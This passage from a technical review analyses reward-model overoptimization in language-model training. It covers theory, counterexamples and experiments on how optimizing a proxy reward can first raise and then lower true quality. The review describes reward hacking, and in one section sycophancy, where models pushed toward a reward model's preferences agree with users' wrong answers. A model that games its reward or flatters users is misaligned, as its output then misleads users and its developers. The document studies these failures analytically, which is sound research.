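The shortfall depends on the error through exp(λ · x), which equals exp(error/β). An error that is the same for every answer still cancels, and *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that such an error can't cause a decline under best-of-n either.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues say that the gap grows exponentially with the error and with 1/β, but this describes the factor better than the gap. The formula divides exp(λ · x) by its own average, and the gap can't exceed the range of the gold reward. In the egg example, the factor is about four times as large for the padded answer as for the full one at λ = 1, and more than a trillion times as large at λ = 20. The gap grows much less:

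| λ | Mean gold reward, trained on gold | Mean gold reward, trained on proxy | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.27 |
| 20 | 1.00 | −0.03 | 1.03 |
| No limit | 1.00 | −0.20 | 1.20 |

A shortfall can occur without overoptimization. At λ = 1, the policy trained on the proxy already falls short of the ideal, but its gold reward is still rising. Comparing at a fixed λ also misses part of the effect of noise. If the error is independent of quality, the formula gives a shortfall of zero, even though the noisy proxy requires more K to reach the same gold reward.

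### Can the curve turn more than once?

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, state a theorem that would greatly restrict the possible curves. It applies to any family of policies with one setting, such as λ or n, that meets two conditions. Raising the setting must multiply an answer's probability by a factor that increases with its proxy reward, and the rate at which its log-probability changes with the setting must also increase with the proxy reward. Both best-of-n and the tilted policy qualify. Under the theorem, if the gold reward is bounded and non-negative, its mean either moves in one direction as the setting rises or changes direction exactly once.

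That would leave four possibilities, which Khalaf and colleagues call monotonic improvement, reward hacking (a rise and then a fall), reward grokking (a fall and then a rise) and immediate decline. Their abstract describes the rise and fall as "an inevitable property" of these methods, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues cite the paper as proof that true reward inevitably declines. Even as stated, the theorem doesn't imply that, since gold reward could improve throughout. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* more accurately describes the theorem as allowing several shapes.

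The theorem is also false as stated. Take four answers with proxy rewards 0, 1, 2 and 3 and gold rewards 0, 1, 0 and 1. Let the base probability of the answer with proxy reward k be proportional to exp(−5k²). The tilted policy's probabilities are then proportional to exp(λ · k − 5k²), and the most probable answer changes from 0 to 1, then to 2, then to 3 as λ grows:

| λ | Most probable answer | Its share | Mean gold reward |
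|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.993 | 0.007 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.987 | 0.987 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.987 | 0.013 |
| 30 | 3 | 0.993 | 0.993 |

Gold reward rises, falls and rises again, although the example meets every condition of the theorem.

Best-of-n can do the same. Suppose that the top 0.001% of answers by proxy reward are good, the rest of the top 0.1% are bad, the rest of the top 10% are good, and all the others are bad. A single draw is good 10% of the time. The best of 50 draws is good 95% of the time, the best of 5,000 only 6% of the time, and the best of a million more than 99.9% of the time.

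### The error in the proof

The proof starts correctly. The derivative of mean gold reward with respect to the setting θ is the average of g(y) · ψ(y, θ), where ψ is the rate of change of the log-probability of answer y. For a fixed θ, ψ is negative for low-scoring answers and positive for high-scoring ones. Since g is never negative, the product changes sign at most once as the proxy reward increases.

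Khalaf and colleagues then use a theorem by Karlin to conclude that the derivative changes sign at most once as θ increases. As stated in *The EM Algorithm is Adaptively-Optimal for Unbalanced Symmetric Gaussian Mixtures* (2021), Karlin's theorem is about the average of a fixed function under changing weights. If the weights are totally positive of high enough order, the average changes sign no more often than the function does. But here the function g · ψ also changes with θ, so the theorem doesn't apply.

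Karlin's theorem also preserves the order of the sign changes when the average has as many as the function. The product g · ψ goes from negative to positive, so if the argument worked, the derivative could change sign only in that order. Gold reward could fall and then rise but never rise and then fall, which would rule out the reward hacking that the paper set out to explain.

### The condition the theorem needs

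The argument works if we apply it to a function that stays fixed. Choose any level c. The tilted policy's mean gold reward is above c exactly when

Σ π0(r) · [h(r) − c] · exp(λ · r)

is positive, where the sum runs over the possible proxy rewards and π0(r) is the base probability of each. As λ changes, this sum changes sign no more often than h(r) − c does as r increases. (This is a version of Descartes' rule of signs, which limits the number of positive roots of a polynomial by counting sign changes in its coefficients.)

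If h has a single peak, then h − c cannot go from positive to negative and back to positive for any constant c. A gold-reward curve that fell and later rose would go from above some level c to below it and back above, so no such curve is possible. The curve can only rise, fall, or rise and then fall. If h has a single trough instead, the same argument shows that the curve can only rise, fall, or fall and then rise.

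The missing condition is that h, the average gold reward at each proxy reward, changes direction at most once. In the four-answer example it changes direction twice. *Unimodality preservation by ratios of functional series and integral transforms* (2024) gives the sign-change rule for sums and integrals. The rule requires weights of order r for functions with up to r − 1 sign changes. A single-peaked h needs order 3, because h − c can change sign twice for some constant c. Khalaf and colleagues assume only order 2, but the exponential weights of the tilted policy satisfy every order.

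Gui and colleagues prove more generally that the gold-reward curve for best-of-n has no more turning points than h. Their proof starts with the value of one extra draw. The draw matters only if it beats the best answer so far, and then it changes gold reward by the difference in h between the two scores. If u is a position in the ranking by proxy reward, from 0 to 1, the chance that the best of the first n draws is below u and the next draw is above it is uⁿ · (1 − u). This is largest at u = n/(n + 1), so the effect of the 100th draw depends mostly on whether h is rising or falling around the top 1% of scores.

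Their result implies that, for a single-peaked h, once an extra draw stops helping, no later draw will help. HedgeTune, Khalaf and colleagues' method for choosing how far to optimize, relies on there being one such point.

### Which of the four curves occurs?

Khalaf and colleagues determine the curve's shape from the slope of gold reward at the lowest and highest proxy ranks. The slope at the highest ranks correctly predicts whether the curve rises or falls for large n. But the slope at the lowest ranks doesn't determine how the curve begins, because best-of-n starts from the base policy, which gives answers of every rank. Suppose gold reward is −(u − 0.1)², so it peaks at the 10th percentile of proxy reward. It rises at the lowest ranks and falls at the highest, so their test predicts an initial improvement. But mean gold reward falls from −0.24 with one draw to −0.38 with two.

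For the tilted policy, the covariance under the base policy gives the correct test at low pressure. At high pressure, what matters is whether the top-scoring answers are better or worse than those just below them. When h turns at most once, these two facts determine the curve:

| Covariance under the base policy | Top-scoring answers, compared with those just below | Gold reward as λ grows |
|---|---|---|
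| Positive | Better | Rises throughout |
| Positive | Worse | Rises, then falls |
| Negative | Better | Falls, then rises |
| Negative | Worse | Falls throughout |

The egg example belongs in the second row. A reward model that is useful on ordinary answers will have a positive covariance, so the curve depends on whether the model is accurate on the answers it scores highest. Samples from the base policy may not include those answers.

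An average over many prompts can change direction more than once even if h has a single peak for each prompt. Gui and colleagues give the example of an easy group of prompts that peaks early and a hard group that peaks late. A second rise in a measured curve therefore wouldn't show that the theory is wrong. A developer who looked only at the average might also not notice that results on some prompts had been getting worse for a long time.

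## Do the measured curves match the prediction?

### The gold-model experiment

Gao and colleagues published the first careful measurements of overoptimization in 2022, and later experiments still follow their design. They used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human judges to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher score as preferred. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy and tracked the gold model's scores for the language model's answers.

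They used two methods, best-of-n and reinforcement learning with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard algorithm that improves the policy in small steps. For best-of-n, n went up to 60,000, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 10 nats. Most of the PPO runs had no KL penalty.

Gold reward rose and then fell under both methods, and two formulas fit the results:

best-of-n: gain = √K · (a − b · √K)

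reinforcement learning: gain = √K · (a − b · ln √K)

The constants a and b depend on the method and the proxy. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so gold reward fell less. Under the best-of-n formula, gold reward peaks at √K = a/(2b), where the gain is a²/(4b). (A caption in the paper gives a/(2b) as the maximum score, but that is the value of √K at which the maximum occurs.)

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, and the formula held. This was an advance prediction, but it extended a curve they had already observed. A test of the theory of tilted policies is stricter because it requires calculating the curve from the base policy's answers before any optimization.

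The formulas describe averages over many prompts, and single prompts are much less regular. For one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-n with a 12-million-parameter proxy chose these answers:

| n | Chosen answer | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A confused passage about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
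| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Each row shows one chosen answer, not an average over repeated draws, so much of the zigzag may be chance. The gold model also scored "pothole" above the correct answer, "sponge", so the gold reward in this experiment is an imperfect measure of quality.

### The best-of-n curve

The best-of-n formula has the same form as the small-K law for tilted policies, A · √K + B · K, with a in place of A and −b in place of B. The match is closer than it first appears, because best-of-n is itself a tilted policy for a different reward. Its density at position u in the proxy's ranking is

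n · u^(n−1) = n · exp( (n − 1) · ln u ).

Best-of-n is exactly the tilted policy for the reward ln u at λ = n − 1, so the law applies to it with ln u in place of r in the formulas for A and B. When the two rewards are jointly normal, the initial slope of the best-of-n curve is about 90% of that of the ordinary tilted policy's curve.

However, the law is guaranteed only near K = 0, and the fit extends to 10 nats, so the guarantee alone doesn't explain why two terms were enough for Gao and colleagues.

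One possible explanation involves h, the average gold reward at each level of proxy reward. Suppose the proxy reward is normally distributed under the base policy, z is its standardized value, and h is a parabola, c · z − e · z². Tilting moves the mean of z to √(2K) and leaves its variance at 1, so the gain in gold reward is exactly

c · √(2K) − 2e · K

at every K. The peak comes when the mean of z reaches the top of the parabola. A peak at 6 nats would then mean that answers start getting worse about 3.5 standard deviations above the average proxy score, a level that roughly one base-policy answer in 4,000 exceeds.

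A researcher could check this by scoring a few tens of thousands of base-policy answers with both models and plotting one score against the other. Gao and colleagues instead fitted a and b to the scores of the optimized policies, so their best-of-n curve is consistent with the theory but wasn't predicted by it. The quadratic must eventually fail because it falls without limit, while the gold reward of a tilted policy approaches that of the answers with the highest proxy scores.

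### The reinforcement-learning curve

The formula for reinforcement learning agrees less well with the law. Its gain divided by √K is a − b · ln √K, which goes to infinity as K goes to zero. For a tilted policy with finite moments, the same ratio approaches the finite value A.

No other policy could produce an infinite ratio either. At small K, a policy gains the most gold reward by tilting on the gold reward itself, which yields about σ · √(2K), where σ is the standard deviation of gold reward. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves that this upper bound holds at every K if gold rewards are normally distributed. The formula must therefore be wrong at very small K, whatever PPO does there. Gao and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that it probably doesn't hold near the origin.

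The fitted constants show the same problem. At K = 1 the logarithm is zero, so a is the gain at one nat. Gao and colleagues could use the same a for every size of proxy, but smaller proxies had a larger b. Below one nat the logarithm is negative, so a larger b means a larger gain, and the formula implies that the worst reward models give the best results in that range.

The formula may still be accurate for the later part of the curve. Gao and colleagues tried a version with ln(1 + √K), which has a finite slope at the start, but it extrapolated substantially worse. They also replaced the logarithm with a power of √K. A power of 1 would give the best-of-n formula, but the best fits had small powers, which behave much like a logarithm. The gold reward curve therefore seems to bend more gradually under PPO than under best-of-n.

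Later results don't separate the two formulas as clearly. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied DPO (direct preference optimization), IPO and SLiC, three methods that train the language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. They trained models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using seven strengths of KL penalty, and had GPT-4 judge how often the models' summaries beat the reference summaries.

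Win rates mostly rose and then fell as K grew, although the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. With weak penalties, most runs did best within the first quarter of one pass through the data. The logarithmic formula fit the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in K, but the best-of-n formula, a quadratic in √K, fit about as well as the logarithmic one.

These curves are weak evidence for the posterior account, because DPO and related methods have no proxy reward specified in advance. Researchers calculate the "implicit reward" from the trained policy itself, so it always matches the policy.

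### Predicting the rise before optimization

Choi and colleagues did calculate A and B in advance. They used collections of machine-written summaries, translations and stories that several people had rated. In most tests one rater's scores served as the proxy and the average of the other raters' scores served as the gold reward, while in another the proxy was GPT-4o's scores. They estimated A and B from 30% of the items, then reweighted the remaining 70% toward high proxy scores and measured the gain in gold reward. At K = 0.10 the results were:

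| Items and proxy | Mean gain | Mean error using A and B | Mean error using A alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries (SummEval), human rater | 0.2147 | 0.0174 | 0.0310 |
| Summaries (SummEval), GPT-4o | 0.0680 | 0.0118 | 0.0165 |
| Translations (WMT), human rater | 0.8524 | 0.0846 | 0.1298 |
| Stories (OpenMEVA), human rater | 0.3327 | 0.0148 | 0.0162 |

The units differ between collections, so only numbers in the same row are comparable. For summaries with a human rater as the proxy, the error was about 14% of the gain with A alone, and adding B reduced it to about 8%. The sign of B also matched the direction of the held-out curve's bend in at least 90% of the splits.

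The early rise and the curvature therefore both match predictions made in advance, though the evidence for the curvature is weaker. B contributed only 1–13% of the predicted gain in a typical split, and its uncertainty interval included zero in 25–53% of splits, depending on the collection.

The experiment is also narrower than the table suggests. Choi and colleagues applied the tilt themselves to a fixed set of existing texts, so the gain had to follow the law apart from a small remainder. The test could have failed only if A and B did not transfer from one set of items to another, or if two terms were not enough. No model generated new text, and the largest K tested was far below the range in which Gao and colleagues saw gold reward fall.

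### A test on sycophancy

The covariance formula also predicts how a particular behavior changes. Shapira and colleagues tested it on sycophancy, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first answer. For each prompt, they had a language model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that gave a factual correction, then scored them all with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average, and this share was similar for reward models of about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters.

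At low optimization pressure, the theory predicts more sycophancy on prompts where agreement scores higher and less on the rest. Shapira and colleagues ran best-of-n on answers from a different language model and found that, as n increased, sycophancy rose on the first group of prompts and fell on the second, as predicted.

The prediction was made in advance, but it was not very risky. The reward model that had scored the agreeing answers higher also selected the winners, so the main uncertainty was whether it would still score agreement higher in answers written without instructions to agree or disagree. The test also covered only the direction of the change, not its size. Shapira and colleagues note that their two sets of instructions may have produced different writing styles, so the reward models may have scored the agreeing answers higher partly because of an encouraging tone.

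They also compared a model before and after PPO and found more sycophancy afterwards. But the comparison used a single publicly available checkpoint and combined all the prompts, so it doesn't show whether training moved the two groups in opposite directions.

### The peak and the fall

Nobody in these experiments predicted the peak from A and B, and Choi and colleagues say they are not forecasting a decline. Under the theory, one can also find the peak by taking gold and proxy scores for enough base-policy answers, reweighting the answers for each λ, and calculating the whole curve. Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest doing this to choose between reward models before training.

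The method needs expensive gold scores and a number of answers that grows roughly as e^K. Khalaf and colleagues also need gold scores to calibrate their stopping point for best-of-n. Gui and colleagues use half of a task to choose a limit on n and the other half to test it. These procedures can locate a peak before deployment, but they do so by measuring how gold and proxy reward are related, which the theory does not specify.

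Gao and colleagues also optimized a policy with 6 billion parameters. It started with a higher gold reward than the smaller policy and gained less, but it peaked at almost the same K, and this similarity has no explanation yet. They suggest that a larger policy may be a better prior, citing the Bayesian view of Korbak and colleagues, but a different prior would normally move the peak. If h is a parabola, the peak stays at the same K only if answers start getting worse the same number of standard deviations above each policy's average score.

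Aouad and colleagues repeated the gold-model design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They collected 8,192 answers to each of 128 test prompts and optimized both by best-of-n and by weighting each answer as the tilted policy would. The height of the peak followed the same formula under both methods as the number of comparisons grew. This supports using best-of-n results as evidence about the tilted policy, at least for the height of the peak. They did not train a policy.

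Gao and colleagues explained the fall only after observing it. Independent, normally distributed noise couldn't have caused it, so they mainly suspected the reward model's behavior on answers unlike those in its training data, such as unusually long ones.

The posterior account makes this explanation more exact by requiring h to fall somewhere, but a developer can't use that condition to predict whether a particular reward model will cause a fall. A proper test would be to measure h on base-policy answers, predict whether and where gold reward will start to fall, and then train a policy to check the prediction.

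### What training adds

The tilted policy is the end point of KL-regularized training, while Gao and colleagues measured policies on the way to an end point. In one idealized kind of training this makes no difference. Suppose the log-probability of every answer changes at a rate equal to r − β · ln(π/π0), minus the policy's average of that quantity. (This is called natural gradient ascent.) The policy is then a tilted policy at every moment t, with pressure

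λ(t) = (1 − e^(−βt)) / β,

or simply λ = t if there is no penalty. A KL penalty in this kind of training determines where the policy stops, but it doesn't change the path.

Gao and colleagues' gold-reward results are consistent with this account. When they trained with KL penalties of different strengths, gold reward depended only on K, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping early. They warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

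The proxy reward did not match the prediction. The penalty raised the proxy reward at a given K, so PPO without a penalty can't have been following the path of tilted policies, which have the highest possible proxy reward for their K. The extra proxy reward brought no measurable gain in gold reward. This is compatible with the theory, because a tilted policy isn't guaranteed to have the highest gold reward for its K.

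Monteiro Paes and colleagues measured how far several methods fall short of that maximum on a summarization task and a safety task. They estimated the highest mean proxy reward possible at each K from 10,000 base-model answers per prompt. Best-of-n was on or near this maximum for every n up to 10,000. PPO, DPO and GRPO (a relative of PPO that compares each answer with others to the same prompt) were well below it at every K tested, even after an extensive search for good settings.

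At the high end, the method partly guarantees the success of best-of-n, because an estimate based on 10,000 answers can't exceed the score of the best one, which is the answer best-of-10,000 returns. DPO's shortfall is less surprising than the others because DPO never uses the reward model. The gap for PPO and GRPO is harder to dismiss. The experiment measured only the reward being optimized, so it shows how badly training can miss its target but not whether the target has low gold reward.

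Choi and colleagues found a similar shortfall at much lower K. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model with DPO on 968 pairs labelled by one reward model, and used a second reward model in place of the gold reward. At an average K of 0.04, the trained policy gained 0.021, while the tilted policy with the same K would have gained 0.042. The forecast from A and B missed the trained policy's gain by 0.017 on average, only slightly better than the error of 0.021 from forecasting no gain.

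Including B improved the forecast for the trained policy, but partly by luck, because B was negative and so lowered the forecast toward a result that was low for other reasons. A alone was more accurate for the tilted policy. Choi and colleagues estimated the trained policy's gain by reweighting 32 existing answers per prompt, so new answers from the model itself might have given a different result.

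Policy changes unrelated to the reward could explain some of the shortfall. Gao and colleagues point out that such changes increase K without changing either the gold or the proxy reward. If they are independent of the useful changes, the two contributions to K add. A policy with half of its K from unrelated changes would then reach the same peak in gold reward at twice the K. PPO used far more K than best-of-n, both to improve and to overoptimize. But it also reached a higher peak in gold reward, which unrelated changes can't explain.

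Some training methods can also lead a policy to give answers often without evidence that they are good. Rafailov and colleagues give an example with three possible answers and two contradictory comparisons. The first answer wins one comparison, and the second wins the other. Any policy that treats those two answers equally minimizes DPO's loss, including one that always gives the third answer, which no judge has seen. In an experiment with a small network and a single comparison, DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to answers outside the data. By contrast, the reward and base policy determine every probability in a tilted policy.

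These differences make K a poor scale for comparing methods. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the curves for PPO and best-of-n looked much more alike, although PPO initially needed a larger increase in proxy reward to achieve the same gold reward. Both methods lost gold reward as the proxy reward kept rising, even though they use K very differently. The proxy is therefore probably the main cause of the fall in gold reward, while the training method strongly affects how large K is when the fall occurs.

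## Is the proxy wrong because the likelihood is wrong or because data are scarce?

If the proxy mainly causes the fall in gold reward, the remedy depends on why the proxy is wrong. Developers may have too few comparisons to estimate the reward well. Or the Bradley–Terry model may misdescribe how judges choose, in which case more comparisons make the estimate more precise without correcting it. Both explanations concern the posterior over reward functions, not the posterior over answers.

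### The pseudo-true reward

Suppose a share w_ij of all comparisons is between answers i and j, and judges prefer i with probability q_ij. With unlimited comparisons, maximum likelihood finds the rewards that minimize

Σ w_ij · KL( q_ij ‖ σ(r_i − r_j) ),

where each term is the divergence between the judges' actual choices on a pair and the predicted ones. The minimizer is the **pseudo-true reward**, the counterpart of the pseudo-true value in the coin example. If judges follow a Bradley–Terry model exactly, every term can be zero and the shares don't matter, provided that comparisons link all the answers. Otherwise the fit is a compromise that depends on the shares.

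According to *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026), a perfect fit is possible if and only if the log-odds of the judges' choices add up to zero around every loop of comparisons, such as A against B, B against C, and C against A. This condition may fail if judges have limited attention and notice some differences more easily than others.

In Xing's example, A is worth 2, B is worth 1 and C is worth 0. Judges readily see that B is better than C, but A's advantages are hard to notice. With one choice of numbers, and equally many comparisons of each pair, the result is:

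| Pair | True difference | Judges who choose the better answer | Share predicted by the fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 60% | 47% |
| A and C | 2 | 60% | 73% |
| B and C | 1 | 88% | 75% |

On every pair, most judges are right, yet the fitted rewards are 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C, so the reward model wrongly ranks B first. More comparisons in the same proportions would never correct this. A would rank first if half the comparisons were between A and B, a quarter between A and C, and a quarter between B and C.

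Xing proves that when choices are close to 50:50, the fit is approximately a weighted least-squares fit to the log-odds. This fit divides the discrepancy around a loop of three pairs in inverse proportion to how often judges compared each pair, so the pair compared least often gets the largest error.

The pairs that matter most under heavy optimization are rare. If a developer draws both answers in each pair from the base policy, only 4.5% of pairs in the egg example will compare a full answer with a padded one. At K = 15 nats, 300,000 pairs would probably not include any of the answers that the policy can concentrate on. The reward model's scores for those answers would then depend entirely on how it generalizes from other answers.

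A model that fits the data perfectly can also recover the wrong reward. If judges add a fixed bonus for length to each answer's quality, the log-odds still sum to zero around every loop and the Bradley–Terry model describes their choices exactly, but the reward it recovers is quality plus the bonus. As with the misrecorded coin, checking the model against more of the same data can't reveal the error.

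Loops that don't sum to zero occur in real data. Xing analyzed 15,001 decisive votes on 74 pairs of models from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. About 4.2% of the weighted, squared variation in log-odds was cyclic, compared with 2.5% expected from sampling noise (p = 0.008). The effect is small, since the best single set of scores loses only about 0.0013 bits per comparison after allowing for noise. Xing cautions that limited attention may not be the cause, because pooling votes across prompts and people can also produce cycles.

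### Judges with different tastes

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study pooling directly. They use **hidden context** for anything that affects a judge's choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the judge is. They prove that if developers sample pairs uniformly, the fitted reward ranks answers by their **Borda count**, which is the average probability that an answer beats the others. (The name comes from a voting rule that scores candidates in the same way.)

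This is because, at the best fit, each answer's predicted wins against all the others must add up to its observed wins. An answer with a higher fitted reward has a higher predicted chance of beating any given opponent, so its total wins must be higher too. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) extends this to an exact system of equations that also covers fits with a penalty on large rewards.

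A Borda count depends on which other answers are in the pool. In Xing's example, adding a lightly reworded copy of A would put A ahead of B, because B would then lose to both A and the copy. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the standard method is sensitive to near-duplicates in this way, and propose giving less weight to answers that resemble others.

Borda counts also don't reflect how strongly each judge prefers an answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families. Most would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US program for low-income students, but the few who need it benefit greatly. Suppose 80% of users lose 0.1 points from a paragraph about the grant and the other 20% gain 5 points. The paragraph is worth 0.92 points on average, but 80% of comparisons favor the answer without it, so the fitted reward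 is ln 4 (about 1.39) points lower with the paragraph than without it. If half the base policy's answers mention the grant, 20% of the tilted policy's answers do at λ = 1 and 0.1% at λ = 5. Gold reward falls as soon as λ rises above 0, and surveying more of the same users only makes the estimate of the 1.39-point gap more precise.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the fitted ranking matches the ranking by average value if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer's value. The two rankings can differ when people disagree more about some answers than about others.

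They found an effect of this kind in a dataset released by Anthropic, in which judges rated half the pairs of answers for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. They tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A model trained only on the harmlessness half scored the harmful answer above the safe one on 4% of these prompts. A model trained on both halves did so on 25%, because its training data did not show which standard the judges had applied to each pair.

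No method can fully correct this from the comparisons alone. Procaccia and colleagues prove that even with two judges, two answers and unlimited data, any algorithm's error in estimating the judges' average reward can be arbitrarily large. Suppose the judges' pooled choices favor the first answer 70% of the time. Both judges might value it 0.85 points above the second. Or one might value it 20 points higher and choose it every time, while the other values it 0.41 points lower and chooses it 40% of the time. Both cases produce the same data, but the average difference is 0.85 in the first and 9.8 in the second.

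### When the model cannot express the right reward

The likelihood can be wrong even when the judges are perfect. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows this for DPO, which has no separate reward model and treats β · ln(π/π0) as the reward. DPO can therefore represent only rewards that correspond to policies the network can express. With unlimited data, it finds the representable reward closest to the true one, measured by the same weighted KL divergence as before.

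Their example has three responses, best, middle and worst, with true rewards of 3, 2 and 1. The policy has a single adjustable weight, θ, and gives them probabilities proportional to e^(−θ), e^θ and 1, so it can make the middle response more likely only by making the best one less likely. The base policy, at θ = 0, gives each response one third of the time. Judges follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

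Comparisons of middle and worst correctly favor middle, which pushes θ up. The other two kinds of comparison favor best and push θ down. The outcome depends on how many there are of each. For β = 1, minimizing the loss gives:

| Training | Best | Middle | Worst | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base policy) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| DPO, 90% of pairs are middle and worst | 0.16 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 1.87 |
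| DPO, equal numbers of each pair | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 2.17 |
| DPO, 90% of pairs are best and middle | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 2.20 |
| KL-regularized training on the true reward | 0.66 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 2.42 |

(Where one pair makes up 90% of the data, the other two make up 5% each.) In the second row, DPO reversed the order of the top two responses and made the policy worse than it was before training, even though every label came from the correct model and the data were unlimited. KL-regularized training on the true reward can't lower the mean true reward below the base policy's with any network, because keeping the base policy is always an option and has zero KL.

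Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable offset to the implicit reward of each training response. They restrict the offsets to reward changes that, to a first approximation, leave the KL-regularized optimum unchanged. After training with AuxDPO on general preference data, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 39% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 27% after DPO and 25% before training. The improvement suggests the misspecification matters in practice, though the offsets might help for other reasons.

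An ordinary reward model is also a network of limited size, so its fit is a projection too. But a developer can make the reward model larger without changing the policy.

### What more comparisons should do

If the proxy is wrong because data are scarce, more comparisons should keep raising the peak gold reward toward the level that optimizing the gold reward directly would reach. If it is wrong because the likelihood is misspecified, the peak should level off below that.

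A wrong likelihood and scarce data can look alike in practice. Xing shows that when judges notice only a fraction of the difference between two answers, the number of comparisons needed to tell which is better grows with the inverse square of that fraction. Judges who notice a tenth as much need about a hundred times as many comparisons. An experiment that stopped early would then seem to show a plateau.

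In their gold-model experiment, Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons gave higher gold reward and less overoptimization, although there was very little improvement below about 2,000. Training for four passes over the same comparisons instead of one didn't change the gold reward, whereas one pass over four times as many comparisons raised it substantially, so the proxies lacked data rather than training time. They found no clean formula for how the curve depends on the number of comparisons.

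### How much optimization can the data support?

Aouad and colleagues derived such a formula from a simple model. There is a large pool of possible answers whose gold rewards are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. Each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. Judges compare M pairs, chosen without knowing the rewards or the future prompt, and the base policy picks among relevant answers without regard to reward. Then no policy with KL distance K can gain more than

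σ · √( 2 · min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) ).

The proof bounds the gain in two ways. For the first bound, recall that the KL-regularized objective can never exceed β · ln Z. If we take the gold reward as r and measure it from its mean, Z is exp(λ²σ²/2) for a normal distribution, so

gain ≤ K/λ + λσ²/2

for every positive λ. The right-hand side is smallest at λ = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ · √(2K).

The second bound comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and on average at most 2pM of these are relevant to the prompt. The policy knows nothing about the rest, so choosing one of them gains nothing on average. Its gain therefore can't exceed the expected value of G, the largest gain available among the relevant compared answers, or zero if none is positive. For any t > 0, e^(tG) is at most 1 plus the sum of e^(t · gain) over those answers, so

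exp(t · E[G]) ≤ E[exp(t · G)] ≤ (1 + 2pM) · exp(t²σ²/2).

Taking logs, dividing by t and choosing the t that minimizes the bound gives σ · √(2 · log(1 + 2pM)). Both bounds hold, so we can use the smaller one.

The formula implies that M comparisons support only about log(2pM) nats of useful optimization, which makes sense because finding an answer with a base probability of e^−K takes about e^K draws. If pM is 1,000, the limit is 7.6 nats, which corresponds to a gain of 3.9 standard deviations. Ten times as many comparisons raise the limit to 9.9 nats and the gain to 4.5 standard deviations. Aouad and colleagues also prove that a good choice of pairs can come within a constant factor of the bound, even when the labels are noisy and follow the Bradley–Terry model.

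This theory covers only proxy error caused by scarce data. In it, the judges' choices depend only on gold reward and random noise, so the achievable gain has no upper limit as K and M grow.

The proof that the bound is nearly achievable uses the posterior mean of each answer's gold reward, given the comparisons, as the proxy. If the prior and likelihood are correct, any policy's expected gold reward equals its expected proxy reward, so optimizing this proxy can't lower gold reward on average. Too little data therefore limits what optimization can gain, but it causes overoptimization only if the developer uses a different proxy, such as a single best-fitting reward model.

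### Testing the formula

Aouad and colleagues then tested how the peak depends on M, using the same 70-billion-parameter gold model and smaller proxies. For each of 1,000 training prompts, they drew 600 answers from a 4-billion-parameter chat model and grouped them into 300 pairs. They trained proxies of three sizes on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons and recorded the highest mean gold reward each proxy reached on the test prompts.

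The peak kept rising over the whole range. For the smallest proxy under best-of-n, they fitted four curves to the peaks from ten values of M, each a constant plus a multiple of one function of M. The share of variation explained, R², was 0.992 for √(log M), 0.990 for log M, 0.803 for √M and 0.571 for M.

The last two functions clearly fail, but the first two, log M and √(log M), are nearly tied. This is because log M only doubles between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, from 6.4 to 12.6, and a square root is almost a straight line over that range. Rescaled to agree at both ends, the two curves never differ by more than about 4% of the total rise. With noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the noiseless ones, log M fit slightly better for the smallest proxy (0.954 against 0.951). With noiseless labels, statistical tests favored √(log M) for the two larger proxies.

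Neither function levels off, but the data don't exclude one that levels off much higher up. For example, the curve a − c · M^(−0.05) has a ceiling, but if we rescale it to match √(log M) at 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the two curves differ between those points by no more than 1% of the total rise. Its ceiling is above the last point by almost three times the measured rise. The experiment does make a nearby plateau unlikely.

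The design also removed most of the misspecification that might cause a plateau. One gold model labelled every pair, so the labels did not reflect conflicting preferences or judges who mistook length for quality. The noisy labels followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

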